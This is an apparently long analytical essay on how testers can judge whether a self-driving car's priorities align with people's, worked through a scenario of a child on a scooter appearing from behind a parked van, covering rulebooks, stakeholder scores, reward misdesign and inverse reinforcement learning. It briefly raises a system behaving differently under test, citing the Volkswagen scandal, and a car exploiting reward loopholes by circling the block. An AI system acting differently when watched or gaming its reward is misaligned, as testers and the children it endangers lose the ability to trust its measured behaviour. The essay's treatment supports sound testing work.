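The program also relies on the car to describe the scene correctly. If the sensors missed a child waiting in plain view, the program would never apply the rule about giving way to her, and the car would appear to comply. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car's description is truthful, but mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a manufacturer's system may behave differently in tests. A tester can avoid the problem by applying the rules to the true positions of everyone on the track or in the simulation.

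Temporal logic can express rules about how a situation unfolds, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". As Collenette and colleagues report, Rizaldi translated part of Germany's overtaking rules into this form and verified the result with proof software. A rule for the scooter scene could be

always (the van could hide a child 3 m from the car's path → speed ≤ 4.9 m/s)

Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, gives the tester a margin as well as a pass or fail result. For the car at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the margin is 4.9 − 8.3 = −3.4 m/s, a clear fail. But the 4.9 m/s limit comes from the envelope calculation, so the rule depends on all of that calculation's assumptions.

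Rules can also conflict, and a rulebook specifies in advance which one takes priority. Censi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule has a function that measures how badly a trajectory, meaning the car's path and its speed along it, violates the rule. The designers then rank the rules. The better of two trajectories is the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. The ranking can be partial, so designers don't have to put every rule above or below every other.

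A rulebook might contain only "do not hit anyone" and, at a lower priority, "do not delay the passenger". If the child stops at the kerb, neither a car at 18 km/h nor one at 30 km/h hits anyone, so the faster car ranks higher because it saves time. If the designers insert "always be able to stop for a hidden child" between the two rules, the slower car ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether someone thought of hidden children when writing the rulebook.

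A strict ranking can also be too rigid. Once the rule about hidden children ranks above delay, no saving of time can justify exceeding the limit by even 1 km/h. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, ask how often a car may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned. They suggest a quota as one practical option, such as putting environmental concerns ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A quota may suit fuel consumption or courtesy, but it suits hidden children badly, because a car that slows at nine vans out of ten does not protect a child behind the tenth.

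### Satisfaction scores for each stakeholder

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft (2025) have tried to score stakeholders' wishes directly. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* gives each stakeholder a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 until the car crosses a threshold and then falls exponentially.

Their example is again a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, with three stakeholders:

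- **The policymaker** cares about lane rules. The score is 1 while the car keeps to its side of the road, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
- **The driver** dislikes waiting. The score is 1 for the first 10 s spent within 12 m of the cyclist, and e^(−0.2(τ − 10)) after τ seconds.
- **The cyclist** wants space. Once the car is closer than 8 m, the score is e^(−0.2(8 − d)) at a distance of d metres. After τ seconds at such close range, where τ is more than 5, it is also multiplied by e^(−0.2(τ − 5)).

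The car replans as soon as any score drops below 0.7. In the simulation, the driver's impatience triggered this after 11.5 s. The car then crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and finished in 18 s, compared with 35 s for a car that stayed behind.

A companion paper combines the scores into one. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, average each stakeholder's score over the whole trajectory and then calculate

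S = B(w) · Σ wᵢFᵢ

where Fᵢ is the average score of stakeholder i, wᵢ is that stakeholder's weight, and the weights add up to 1. B(w) is a balance factor. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal, and falls to 0 if anyone has no weight at all.

With equal weights, the overtake that left the cyclist the *least* room ranked best of four options, and staying behind ranked worst. Averaging over time may be part of the reason, because a close pass lasts only a moment while following lasts much longer. Such averaging would be a serious flaw near a child, who may be in danger for one second of a thirty-second trip.

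The method needs a new set of functions for the scooter scene. Suppose the speed limit is 30 km/h and the child's score is 1 when the car's speed v is at most 4.9 m/s, and e^(−0.2(v − 4.9)) above that. If the car passes the van at 30 km/h, the child's score is 0.50. The passenger's score is 1 because the passenger loses no time, and the policymaker's is 1 because the car is within the limit. The equal-weight average of the three scores is 0.83.

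The car passes if the tester requires an average score of at least 0.7, but fails if every stakeholder's score must reach 0.7, because the child's is lower. The steepness of the curve matters just as much. Changing the steepness constant from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the child's score to 0.71, and the car then passes under either rule. The constant therefore helps determine how much danger to the child the test accepts, though this isn't obvious from the formula.

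The weights also involve an implicit value judgement. For the average to fall below 0.7, the child would need more than 60% of the total weight. The balance factor makes it harder to give the child that much weight, because it penalises unequal weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it would cut even a perfect trajectory's score to 0.40 according to the published formula, or 0.487 according to the paper's own example.

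For any fixed set of weights, the factor multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount, so it never changes which trajectory the car chooses. It discourages designers from ignoring a stakeholder, but doesn't make the car treat that stakeholder any better.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine the right weights and that small changes in them can abruptly switch the preferred trajectory. But anyone can see the weights and argue about them, which is an advantage over a neural network, where this is much harder. For a child's safety, requiring a minimum score for each stakeholder seems better than averaging the scores, because a passenger's high score for arriving on time then can't offset a frightened child's low score.

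### A reference driver who reacts

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model represents a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the right part of the road, so it is a tougher benchmark than the average driver.

*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) explains how the model sets its response time. A driver begins with an expectation, for example that the child will stay on the pavement, and responds once enough evidence has contradicted it. In the simple version of the model, an analyst marks when the first surprising evidence appears and when the conflict has become obvious. The longer the time between these two points, the longer the model's response time. The researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

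The model responds fairly quickly to a child who runs out from behind a van, because there is little doubt that the child is entering the road. It responds more slowly to a child who drifts towards the kerb for several seconds. Another part of the model then sets the braking, which builds up over a short time.

In the scooter example, suppose for illustration that the reference driver responds after 1.0 s. The driver approaches at 30 km/h and has not slowed by the time the child reaches the car's path. The automated car responds in 0.3 s and has slowed to 12 km/h by then, so it does better than the reference driver and passes the test. Waymo relied on a similar comparison when it claimed that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

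This is a reasonable way to judge reactive braking, but both drivers start at 30 km/h, so the comparison can't show whether that speed was too fast. A human who passed the van at 15 km/h would stop within 5.4 m even with a response time of 1.0 s, while the automated car needs 7.5 m. A tester could give the reference driver its own approach speed, but would then have to decide what that speed should be, and the drivers in Cologne showed that ordinary driving is a poor guide.

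### Human ratings and learned judges

A tester can also ask people which driving they prefer instead of using formulas. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, contains 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult situations. For some of them, people scored several possible trajectories from 0 to 10. A new trajectory gets the same score as a rated one if the two are close enough after three and five seconds. Beyond that distance, its score falls as the gap grows.

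The permitted gap along the road is roughly 4 m at three seconds, and smaller at low speeds. Over three seconds, a car at 30 km/h travels 10 m further than one at 18 km/h, so this method can tell them apart if the raters scored both speeds. It would not reliably separate 18 km/h from 21 km/h, because those cars end up only 2.5 m apart.

*DriveCritic* (2025) replaces the human raters with a learned judge. It collects people's choices between pairs of trajectories in scenes where context matters, and uses them to train a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to pick the trajectory that people would prefer. The judge can score thousands of runs without further human ratings, but it may also pick up patterns that have little to do with children. If people usually chose the smoother trajectory in the training examples, for instance, the judge might favour the car that keeps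 a steady 30 km/h past the van.

Whether people find 30 km/h acceptable can't be calculated, so raters have to be asked. Raters who see a van and an empty crossing may find the speed normal. If they caught sight of the scooter a moment earlier, they'll probably rate the car lower, and if they have already watched the child ride out, they'll judge with hindsight. The fairest method is probably to stop the video when the car has to choose its speed and ask for a rating then. The result also depends on who the raters are. The child isn't among them, and a panel of adults who drive to work may give a different answer from a panel of parents.

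Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, raise the more basic objection that one can't derive what is right from facts about what people do or prefer alone. Philosophers call trying to do so the naturalistic fallacy. A speed of 30 km/h isn't ethical just because most raters are happy with it, as dishonesty wouldn't be ethical just because honest people were rare. The objection also applies to a reference driver based on typical human behaviour, and even to surveys of what people think drivers *ought* to do.

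Kim and colleagues would start from independently justified principles and use observation to check whether the conditions for acting on them hold. For the scooter, one principle might be that a car must not put a child in serious danger to save its passenger a few seconds. Testers would then measure how fast children ride out from behind vans and how many seconds the passenger would save.

Their objection is weaker against an alignment test that claims only to check whether a car drives as certain people want, because ratings are good evidence of what people want. A developer commits the fallacy by presenting a high rating as proof that the car drives ethically.

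### The verdicts on 30 km/h

The table applies each criterion to the same car and the same child.

| Criterion | Verdict at 30 km/h | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, 2017 paper | Pass | Requiring the car to expect hidden children |
| Graubohm and colleagues' speed limit | Pass, up to 35 km/h | A response time above about 0.4 s |
| Stationary when the child arrives | Fail, limit 18 km/h | Assuming a slower child |
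| Mobileye's average-speed test | Fail, limit 17 km/h | Assuming a faster child |
| Highway Code rules | No "must" broken | Turning the advice on parked vehicles into a duty with a number |
| Rulebook | Pass or fail | A rule about hidden children that ranks above delay |
| Delft scores, equal-weight average | Pass, 0.83 | Giving the child most of the weight |
| Delft scores, minimum for each stakeholder | Fail, 0.50 for the child | A gentler curve |
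| Reference driver | Pass | A slower approach speed for the reference driver |
| Human ratings | Unknown | The choice of raters and what they see |

A tester can combine several of these criteria. Requiring the car to be stationary when the child arrives is a good test of precautionary slowing, and comparing the car with a reference driver is a good test of reactive braking. Parents and other stakeholders could help decide how fast the car should assume a child might move. The tester should set the criteria and this speed before the first run, because a developer who can choose the criterion afterwards will easily find one that a car travelling at 30 km/h passes.

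## What observed driving can prove about a car's priorities

If the car passes the van at 18 km/h in a test, its policy may give the child's safety a lot of weight, or the car may have slowed for a reason that won't apply on the next street. Several groups of researchers have worked out how much a tester can learn about a policy's weights by only watching the car, and their results are fairly discouraging.

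### What slowing at the van reveals

Suppose the car slows whenever

p·H > D

where p is the chance that the child enters the road, H the weight the policy puts on harm to her, and D the weight it puts on delay. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only the ratio H/D matters. The car slows when the ratio is greater than 1/p.

A tester stages a scene in which p is 0.1, and the car slows. This shows only that H/D is more than 10, so cars with ratios of 11 and 50 both pass. The child's mother might have a ratio of 1,000, which means that she wants the car to slow whenever p exceeds 0.001. At a van where p is 0.002, the expected harm is twice as bad as the delay by her weights but only a tenth as bad by the weights of the car with a ratio of 50, so that car keeps its speed.

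Most parked vans hide nobody, so a parent who asks a car to slow down as a precaution is probably thinking of many vans where p is well below 0.02. The car with a ratio of 50 doesn't slow down for any of those vans, although it passed the test.

The tester can learn more by varying p. If the car slows at 0.03 but not at 0.01, its ratio lies between 33 and 100, and testing values of p between those two narrows the range. But to stage a scene with a p of 0.002, the tester has to know how often a child rides out from behind such a van, and the car has to arrive at the same estimate.

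### A driver's test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out in *Value Alignment Verification* to design a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot, using as few questions as possible. They describe a person's values as a reward function, which gives each situation a score. The value of a policy in a situation is the total expected reward from following the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

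A policy π′ is ε-value aligned with a person whose reward function is R if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

V* is the highest value any policy could achieve by the person's standards, and V^π′ is the value the tested policy achieves by the same standards. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

The words "in every situation" are important for the child because they mean a car cannot make up for passing vans too fast by driving well on motorways, as it could if the tester averaged over a whole trip.

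The tester still has to choose ε, and the units make this awkward. If we treat the van as a single decision and measure everything in units of D, the car with a ratio of 50 does worst by the mother's weights when p is 0.02, because it still doesn't slow there. The expected harm is then 20, while slowing would have meant a loss of 1, so the car falls short by 19. A tester who had set ε at 20, perhaps because that seemed small next to the reward for a whole trip, would call this car aligned.

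Brown and colleagues then look for the smallest test T that meets two conditions:

- A policy that falls short by more than ε in some situation passes with probability at most δ_fpr.
- A policy that stays within ε in every situation fails with probability at most δ_fnr.

A regulator would presumably set δ_fpr, the limit on the rate of false passes, much lower than δ_fnr, the limit on the rate of false failures, because a false pass puts the child at risk while a false failure costs the developer money.

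### From choices to weights

The test builds on *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from the behaviour it produces. Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that this set is large.

Each choice the car makes at a van rules out some combinations of H and D. Slowing at p = 0.1 leaves only those where 0.1H ≥ D, and keeping speed at p = 0.01 leaves only those where D ≥ 0.01H. If the policy also has weights for comfort or fuel, the combinations have more dimensions, but each choice still rules out all those on one side of a boundary.

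Unfortunately, H = D = 0 satisfies both inequalities. Any behaviour is consistent with a car that has no priorities, because such a car rates every action as equally good. It could therefore behave quite differently at the next van.

Brown and colleagues therefore use a stricter set, which contains only reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the person too. They obtain it by requiring strict inequalities between good and bad actions. For the mother with a ratio of 1,000, two scenes give a usable test. The car should slow at p = 0.002 and keep its speed at p = 0.0005, so that

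0.002H − D > 0 and D − 0.0005H > 0

Any car with a ratio between 500 and 2,000 passes. Adding the scene with p = 0.1 would not rule out any more cars, because a car that slows at 0.002 under this rule also slows at 0.1. The researchers use linear programming to remove such redundant scenes automatically.

The test compares the car with only one reward function. If the passenger's ratio is 50, a car that passes the mother's test will fail the passenger's, so someone still has to decide whose weights to use.

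### Asking the car directly

Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can establish exact alignment if the tester can ask the robot about its rewards or preferences. The number of questions needed depends on what the robot can answer. In the table, k is the number of features weighted in the reward function, and d is the largest number of situations that can directly follow an action.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed |
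|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 |
| The reward in chosen situations | At most k |
| The value of situations and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two trajectories is better | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision required |

The proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that maximises its own expected reward. It also assumes that the robot and the person describe situations with the same features, and that each one's reward is a weighted sum of those features.

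Thornton and colleagues' crosswalk policy might nearly meet these conditions, because it plans from an explicit belief about the pedestrian. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking has no H to read out. It might be able to rank two trajectories, but the tester would have to trust that the ranking reflects how the car drives.

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that features can be very complex, and that recent robots can detect when they lack a feature and ask a person about it. Near the van, an important feature is the risk that a hidden child rides out. If the car and the tester estimate this risk differently, their weights apply to different features, even if the weights match perfectly.

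### Watching without asking

A tester who can only observe actions can prove much less. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a small artificial world, because a policy may act partly at random. A car that randomly fails to slow at one van in a hundred, on average, has a 37% chance of slowing at all of 100 test vans and a 5% chance of slowing at all of 300.

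A car may decide differently when a test is repeated, even though driving software normally gives the same output for the same input. Light, sensor noise and timing vary slightly from run to run, and a small difference in input may be enough to change the decision.

The researchers also tried three shortcuts for choosing the situations in which to observe a robot. The first picks situations where the best action is much better than the average one, so it would favour a van outside a school over an empty road. In simple grid worlds it needed far more questions than the other two, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complex. The second, which chose a few especially informative trajectories, was nearly perfect. The third picked one situation for each inequality that wasn't redundant, which made the tests shorter but let more misaligned robots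 pass. All three shortcuts can pass a misaligned robot, though none was designed to fail an aligned one.

### Two artificial worlds

Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same situations and reward function.

The method resembles a series of bets. The tester scales the mother's rewards so that an undisturbed trip scores 1 and hitting the child scores 0. With her ratio of 1,000, a delay scores 0.999. The tester then lets a delayed car either stay delayed or take a gamble that ends in an undisturbed trip or in hitting the child. The car should refuse the gamble in an environment where the probability of hitting the child is 0.0015, and accept it in one where the probability is 0.0005.

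A car with a ratio of 50 accepts the first gamble, so it fails. Any car that makes both choices correctly has a ratio between about 667 and 2,000. Using probabilities closer to 0.001 would narrow this range.

Testing in two environments still takes a lot of work, because the tester has to see the robot's complete policy in both, meaning its choice in every possible situation. The robot must also be rational and know the true odds. A test track can't present a car with a 0.15% chance of hitting a child. A simulation could, but the result would be misleading if the car misjudged the odds.

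### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried preference questions in a simple driving simulator. Each question was which of two trajectories near another car was better. In the main experiment, a program with a randomly chosen reward function answered in place of a human. The researchers collected between 10 and 100 answers and turned them into a test by removing duplicates, redundant questions and pairs of trajectories whose values differed by less than ε.

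They then applied each test to simulated robots, aiming for about half of them to be aligned. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these used only 6 of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved the results only slightly.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the stand-in on a pool of more than 1,000 similar questions, excluding near-ties. The six-question test therefore predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire. The experiment didn't check whether either one predicted how a robot would drive.

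The researchers also ran a small pilot using their own preferences. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. They judged a reward function to be aligned if a trajectory it produced seemed reasonable. They admit that this procedure is "unjustified", since a reward function can produce a reasonable trajectory and still go wrong in situations that the trajectory never reaches, which could easily include a child riding out from behind a van.

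### The same driving from different estimates

So far we have assumed that the car estimates p correctly. Suppose instead that its policy has the mother's ratio of 1,000 but its perception system underestimates p by a factor of 20. It slows when (p/20) × 1,000 is greater than 1, which is when p exceeds 0.02. A car with a ratio of 50 and perfect estimates slows at the same threshold.

| H/D | Estimate of p | Slows when the true p exceeds |
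|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Correct | 0.001 |
| 50 | Correct | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 20 times too low | 0.02 |
| 50 | 20 times too high | 0.001 |

If the car's estimate of p is c times the true value, it slows when c·p·H > D. We can infer c·H/D from its driving, but not how much of this comes from its estimates and how much from its priorities. Testing scenes with different values of p doesn't separate the two if c is the same in every scene.

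The difference matters when engineers try to repair the car. If they respond to an underestimate by multiplying H by 20, the car will drive past vans as the mother wants, but it will overreact wherever its estimates were already right. The car in the last row is more worrying. It passes every test the mother could set, but only because its perception system raises too many alarms. If an update corrects this, the car will no longer slow down at most of the vans she cares about.

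Experiments that change what the car perceives while leaving the danger as it is can sometimes separate the two explanations.

### Why more observation may not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem arises much more generally. They studied how a machine could infer what people want, but the mathematics applies equally to inferring a car's priorities. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs.

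Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could always produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. A car that slows at every van might therefore have a reward function that favours hitting children and a planner that always picks the action that scores lowest on it.

This explanation is absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that the version with both the goals and the planner reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. A tester needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation can supply.

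Such assumptions are often reasonable for a car, because its engineers know how they built the planner and can inspect the software. An outside tester with only a speed trace has much less evidence for them.

The same problem affects attempts to learn human priorities from driving. The students in Cologne hardly ever braked near children. They may have given little weight to harm, or they may have thought the children were very unlikely to step out. A reference driver based on the wrong explanation would behave badly wherever children were likely to step out.

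Even if the planner is perfectly rational and the tester knows what it believes, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged when the data are unlimited. Some of these changes, known as potential shaping, are harmless because they don't alter the best policy in any environment. For example, a designer could give the car a bonus for reaching the crossing and subtract it when the car leaves, increasing the amount subtracted to offset the discounting of later rewards.

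Another kind of change is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose one car has a penalty of 50 for hitting the child, and another has a penalty of 0.5 for passing a van at full speed, whatever the child does. Both put a weight of 1 on delay. On a quiet street where p is 0.01, the expected penalty is 0.5 for both, so neither slows. Outside a school where p is 0.1, the first car's expected penalty rises to 5, so it slows, while the second car's stays at 0.5 and it drives past at full speed.

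Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in one environment may be "essentially unconstrained" when someone uses it in another, where the same actions have different chances of leading to each outcome. The result assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after the action, which seems natural when the outcome is whether a child gets hit.

Testing in varied environments is the best-known remedy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, for a class of agents whose choices are partly random in a known way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently different environments can carry over to a new one even when they are only partly identified. Testers should therefore observe the car on quiet streets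 as well as near schools, though this won't reveal a constant error in the car's estimates.

Recent theory has not removed the basic limits on inferring a car's priorities from its driving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, even under a standard model of how the agent chooses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can differ freely in situations that the agent's policy never reaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance fits a reward function of the standard kind, though not necessarily the agent's own. A reward function's perfect fit to the car's driving is therefore poor evidence that the tester has found the car's priorities.

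### Priorities that developers wrote down

A developer could try to show what a car prioritizes by publishing its reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives good reasons to check that function carefully. It reviews 19 papers in which a car learns to drive by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error to earn more reward, and examines ten of them in detail.

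They propose eight sanity checks. The examples in the table apply them to a car that has to pass the van.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe hints about how to drive | A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane discourages moving away from the van |
| Order of preference | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than leaving the car parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The score favours driving even if the car crashes every 100 km |
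| Loopholes | The car circles the block to collect rewards for progress |
| Missing outcomes | Frightening the child costs nothing |
| Outcomes counted twice | Both the collision penalty and the repair bill include a dented bumper |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designers adjusted the weights on streets without parked vans |
| Incomplete description | The developer doesn't publish how heavily the car discounts later rewards |

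A reward function is flawed if it fails any of the first four checks, and failing any of the others is a warning. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly included hints about how to drive. Such a hint could do real damage near a van, where the car needs the extra room.

The researchers examined ten papers in detail. For nine of them, they could compare how the paper's reward function scored a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

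To measure tolerance of risk, Knox and colleagues find the probability q of a successful trip at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = q·G(success) + (1 − q)·G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 1 and a crash halfway scores −9. Then q is 0.9, which means nine successful trips for every crash, or one crash every 95 km. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to make the crash about 100,000 times as bad as a successful trip is good.

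None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would score driving higher than staying parked for a car that crashed at about 2,000 times the rate the researchers roughly estimated for such a teenager.

These figures describe how much risk the reward functions allow, and the trained cars may well have crashed less often than the figures imply. All nine are also research prototypes published between 2017 and 2020, one of them for a racing game, so they are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The low penalties may have had a practical purpose, because a car that receives a huge penalty for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its proper level.

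The way teams design reward functions is harder to excuse. Eight teams told the researchers how they had chosen theirs, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. The resulting weights reflect the streets where each team happened to test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design received too little attention, and noted that the same limitations affect the objectives in more conventional driving software.

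### When it is enough to limit bad behaviour

A tester could reasonably say that parents need a car to pass vans slowly enough and don't need to know its priorities, since a car that slows down because of a strange reward function protects a child just as well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) supports this view with a method that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, although it may never recover that function. Skalse and colleagues similarly say that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

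This reply seems right when the claim is narrow enough. A tester might want to show that one version of the software passes parked vans at no more than 18 km/h, in daylight, on streets with a 30 km/h limit, at least 99% of the time. The tester can check this by measuring speeds, provided the test streets are typical of those the car will use and the car doesn't behave differently during tests. The verdict is the same whether a failure comes from low weights or low estimates.

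The permitted failure rate also has to account for the size of the fleet. If the cars pass a million vans and a child rides out at 0.2% of them, then at a failure rate of 1%, about 20 children will ride out in front of a car that hasn't slowed. One car on a test track might never produce such a case.

Limiting bad behaviour in known conditions is not enough if the developer wants to claim that the car will also drive well in a new town or outside a new school. The car with a fixed penalty for passing vans at full speed would drive exactly like a better one on every quiet street but fail at the school gate. To support the claim, the tester has to run new tests in the new places or find good evidence about how the car estimates risk and how heavily it weighs harm.

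A software update can have the same effect even if the car stays on its usual streets. If false alarms have been hiding a ratio of 50, better perception will make the car more dangerous near vans. The developer should therefore repeat the test even after an update that seems only to improve the car.

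## Specifying the scenario of the child on the scooter

Anyone who tests a car near a child should describe the test precisely enough for others to repeat it. If testers specify only that a child rides out from behind a van, one laboratory could send the scooter out at 5 km/h and another at 15 km/h, and the same car might pass the first test and fail the second.

### From a sentence to a test case

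Engineers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "a child on a kick scooter rides out from behind a parked van as the car approaches a crossing". A logical scenario turns that sentence into parameters and gives each a range, for example a scooter speed of 3 to 15 km/h. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, which makes it one test case.

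Parents can judge whether the sentence describes what worries them, but a laboratory can only run the concrete version. Most of the decisions that affect the result are made when someone chooses the ranges that turn the sentence into concrete tests. If the scooter's speed range ends at 8 km/h, no test case will include a faster child.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published several standards for specifying test scenarios. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, ISO 34503 covers how to describe the conditions in which a system may drive, and ISO 34504 covers how to label and sort scenarios. ISO 34502 sets out the overall process and groups the causes of critical situations into problems with perception, the behaviour of other traffic, and problems with controlling the vehicle. The scooter scenario combines the first two, since the van hides the child and the child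 then rides out. But ISO 34502 applies to limited-access highways, where a child on a scooter should not be present, so a tester can borrow its process but will have to write the scenario from scratch.

ASAM OpenSCENARIO, an industry association's standard, provides a file format that different simulators can read. A file in its XML version lists the road users, their actions, and the condition that triggers each action. A separate file describes the road. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) refers carmakers to public OpenSCENARIO files for the exact paths in one of its head-on tests.

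Even with a shared format, the choice of trigger can change what a test measures. Suppose the tester times the scooter so that the child and a car at 30 km/h would reach the same point together. A car that drives the last 20 m at 18 km/h arrives 1.6 s later. By then the child, moving at 3 m/s, is almost 5 m further on and has left the car's path, so the tester learns nothing about how the car brakes for her. If she instead comes into view when the car is 8 m from her path, slow and fast cars have the same distance in which to respond.

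### The parameters

The ranges below are illustrative, and so is the test case in the third column.

| Parameter | Range | One test case | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed 60 m before the van | 20–50 km/h | 30 km/h | Speed limits, traffic measurements |
| Scooter's speed | 3–15 km/h | 11 km/h | Measurements outside schools |
| Scooter's heading | 0° (straight across) to 60° | 0° | Recordings of crossings |
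| Child's distance from the kerb at the trigger | 0–4 m | 2 m | Recordings, street layouts |
| Occlusion | None, parked car, parked van, stopped vehicle, hedge | Parked van | Crash records |
| Child's height | 1.0–1.5 m | 1.2 m | Growth charts |
| Adult | None, beside her, behind her, ahead of her, across the road | None | Parents |
| Crossing | Zebra, traffic lights, central refuge, junction without markings, none | Zebra | Crash records |
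| Following vehicle | None, or 1–4 s behind | 2 s behind | Traffic recordings |
| Light | Day, dusk, low sun, lit street at night, unlit street | Day | Crash records |

The first row gives the car's speed well before it reaches the van because the car has to choose its own speed from that point on. If a tester instead fixed the speed at which it reaches the van, the car could not slow down beforehand as a precaution.

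### Where a range can come from

In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues combined German and Swedish crash records with measurements of ordinary traffic to help make Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests more realistic. They focused on crashes in which a car going straight hit someone crossing its path.

Crash records and traffic measurements suggest very different speed ranges. In reconstructed German crashes, cars averaged 37 km/h two seconds before hitting a pedestrian who came from the right, and 44 km/h for one who came from the left. Cars in general averaged 24 km/h two seconds before a Norwegian crossing with a 50 km/h limit, and 16 km/h at a Stockholm crossing with a 30 km/h limit. A range based only on these two crossings would leave out many of the speeds at which cars hit people, while crash records leave out every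 approach that ended without a crash.

The difference matters even more for the scooter. Pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h in the German crashes (standard deviation 4.4 km/h) and 5.3 km/h in the middle of the Stockholm crossing (standard deviation 1.2 km/h). Our assumed scooter speed of 3 m/s (10.8 km/h) is less than one standard deviation above the crash average but more than four above the Stockholm average. A tester could therefore consider the same speed fairly ordinary or extremely rare, depending on which data they used.

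Neither average is specific to children, let alone children on scooters, so 3 m/s remains an assumption. Measuring scooter speeds outside a few schools would probably take a few mornings, and would be much better than using a pedestrian speed.

Petersson and colleagues also found that people in Stockholm sped up just before stepping into the road, unlike the dummies in typical tests. In Norway, many people walked over the crossing at an angle. A child who pushes off at the kerb and takes the shortest way to her friends would both speed up and cross at an angle, so a constant speed and a heading of 0° make the scenario easier to repeat but less realistic.

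The researchers then examined 140 crashes in detail and found that something had blocked the view in 67 of them. It was a moving or temporarily stopped vehicle in 32 cases and a parked one in 12. The sample wasn't random, so these proportions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that testers should sometimes hide the child behind a vehicle in traffic. This scenario is also harder, because the vehicle may move off just as she appears.

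The type of crossing depends on the country. Of the German crashes, 23% happened at a designated crossing, compared with 61% of those in a Swedish insurance database. A tester in Britain or California would need local figures.

Human-factors experiments can supply ranges for values that depend on how people react, such as how small a gap a child will accept in front of a car. Parents are a good source for the adult's position, since they know how far ahead they let a child ride. They may also know of places that aren't in a crash database because no one has been hurt there yet, such as a hedge or a delivery bay where children often appear without warning.

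### Choosing among 390,625 cases

Five values for each of eight parameters give 5⁸ = 390,625 test cases, and using all ten parameters in the table would give nearly 9.8 million. At ten minutes per case, testing the eight parameters on a track would take more than 30 years of eight-hour working days. A simulator that runs one case per second would finish the same cases in less than five days, but with ten values for each of the eight parameters it would take over three years.

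Testers start by removing combinations that can't happen or make no difference. For example, a child holding an adult's hand won't ride at 15 km/h. Testers should keep combinations in which the child does something foolish, because a six-year-old may well ride into the road in the dark without looking.

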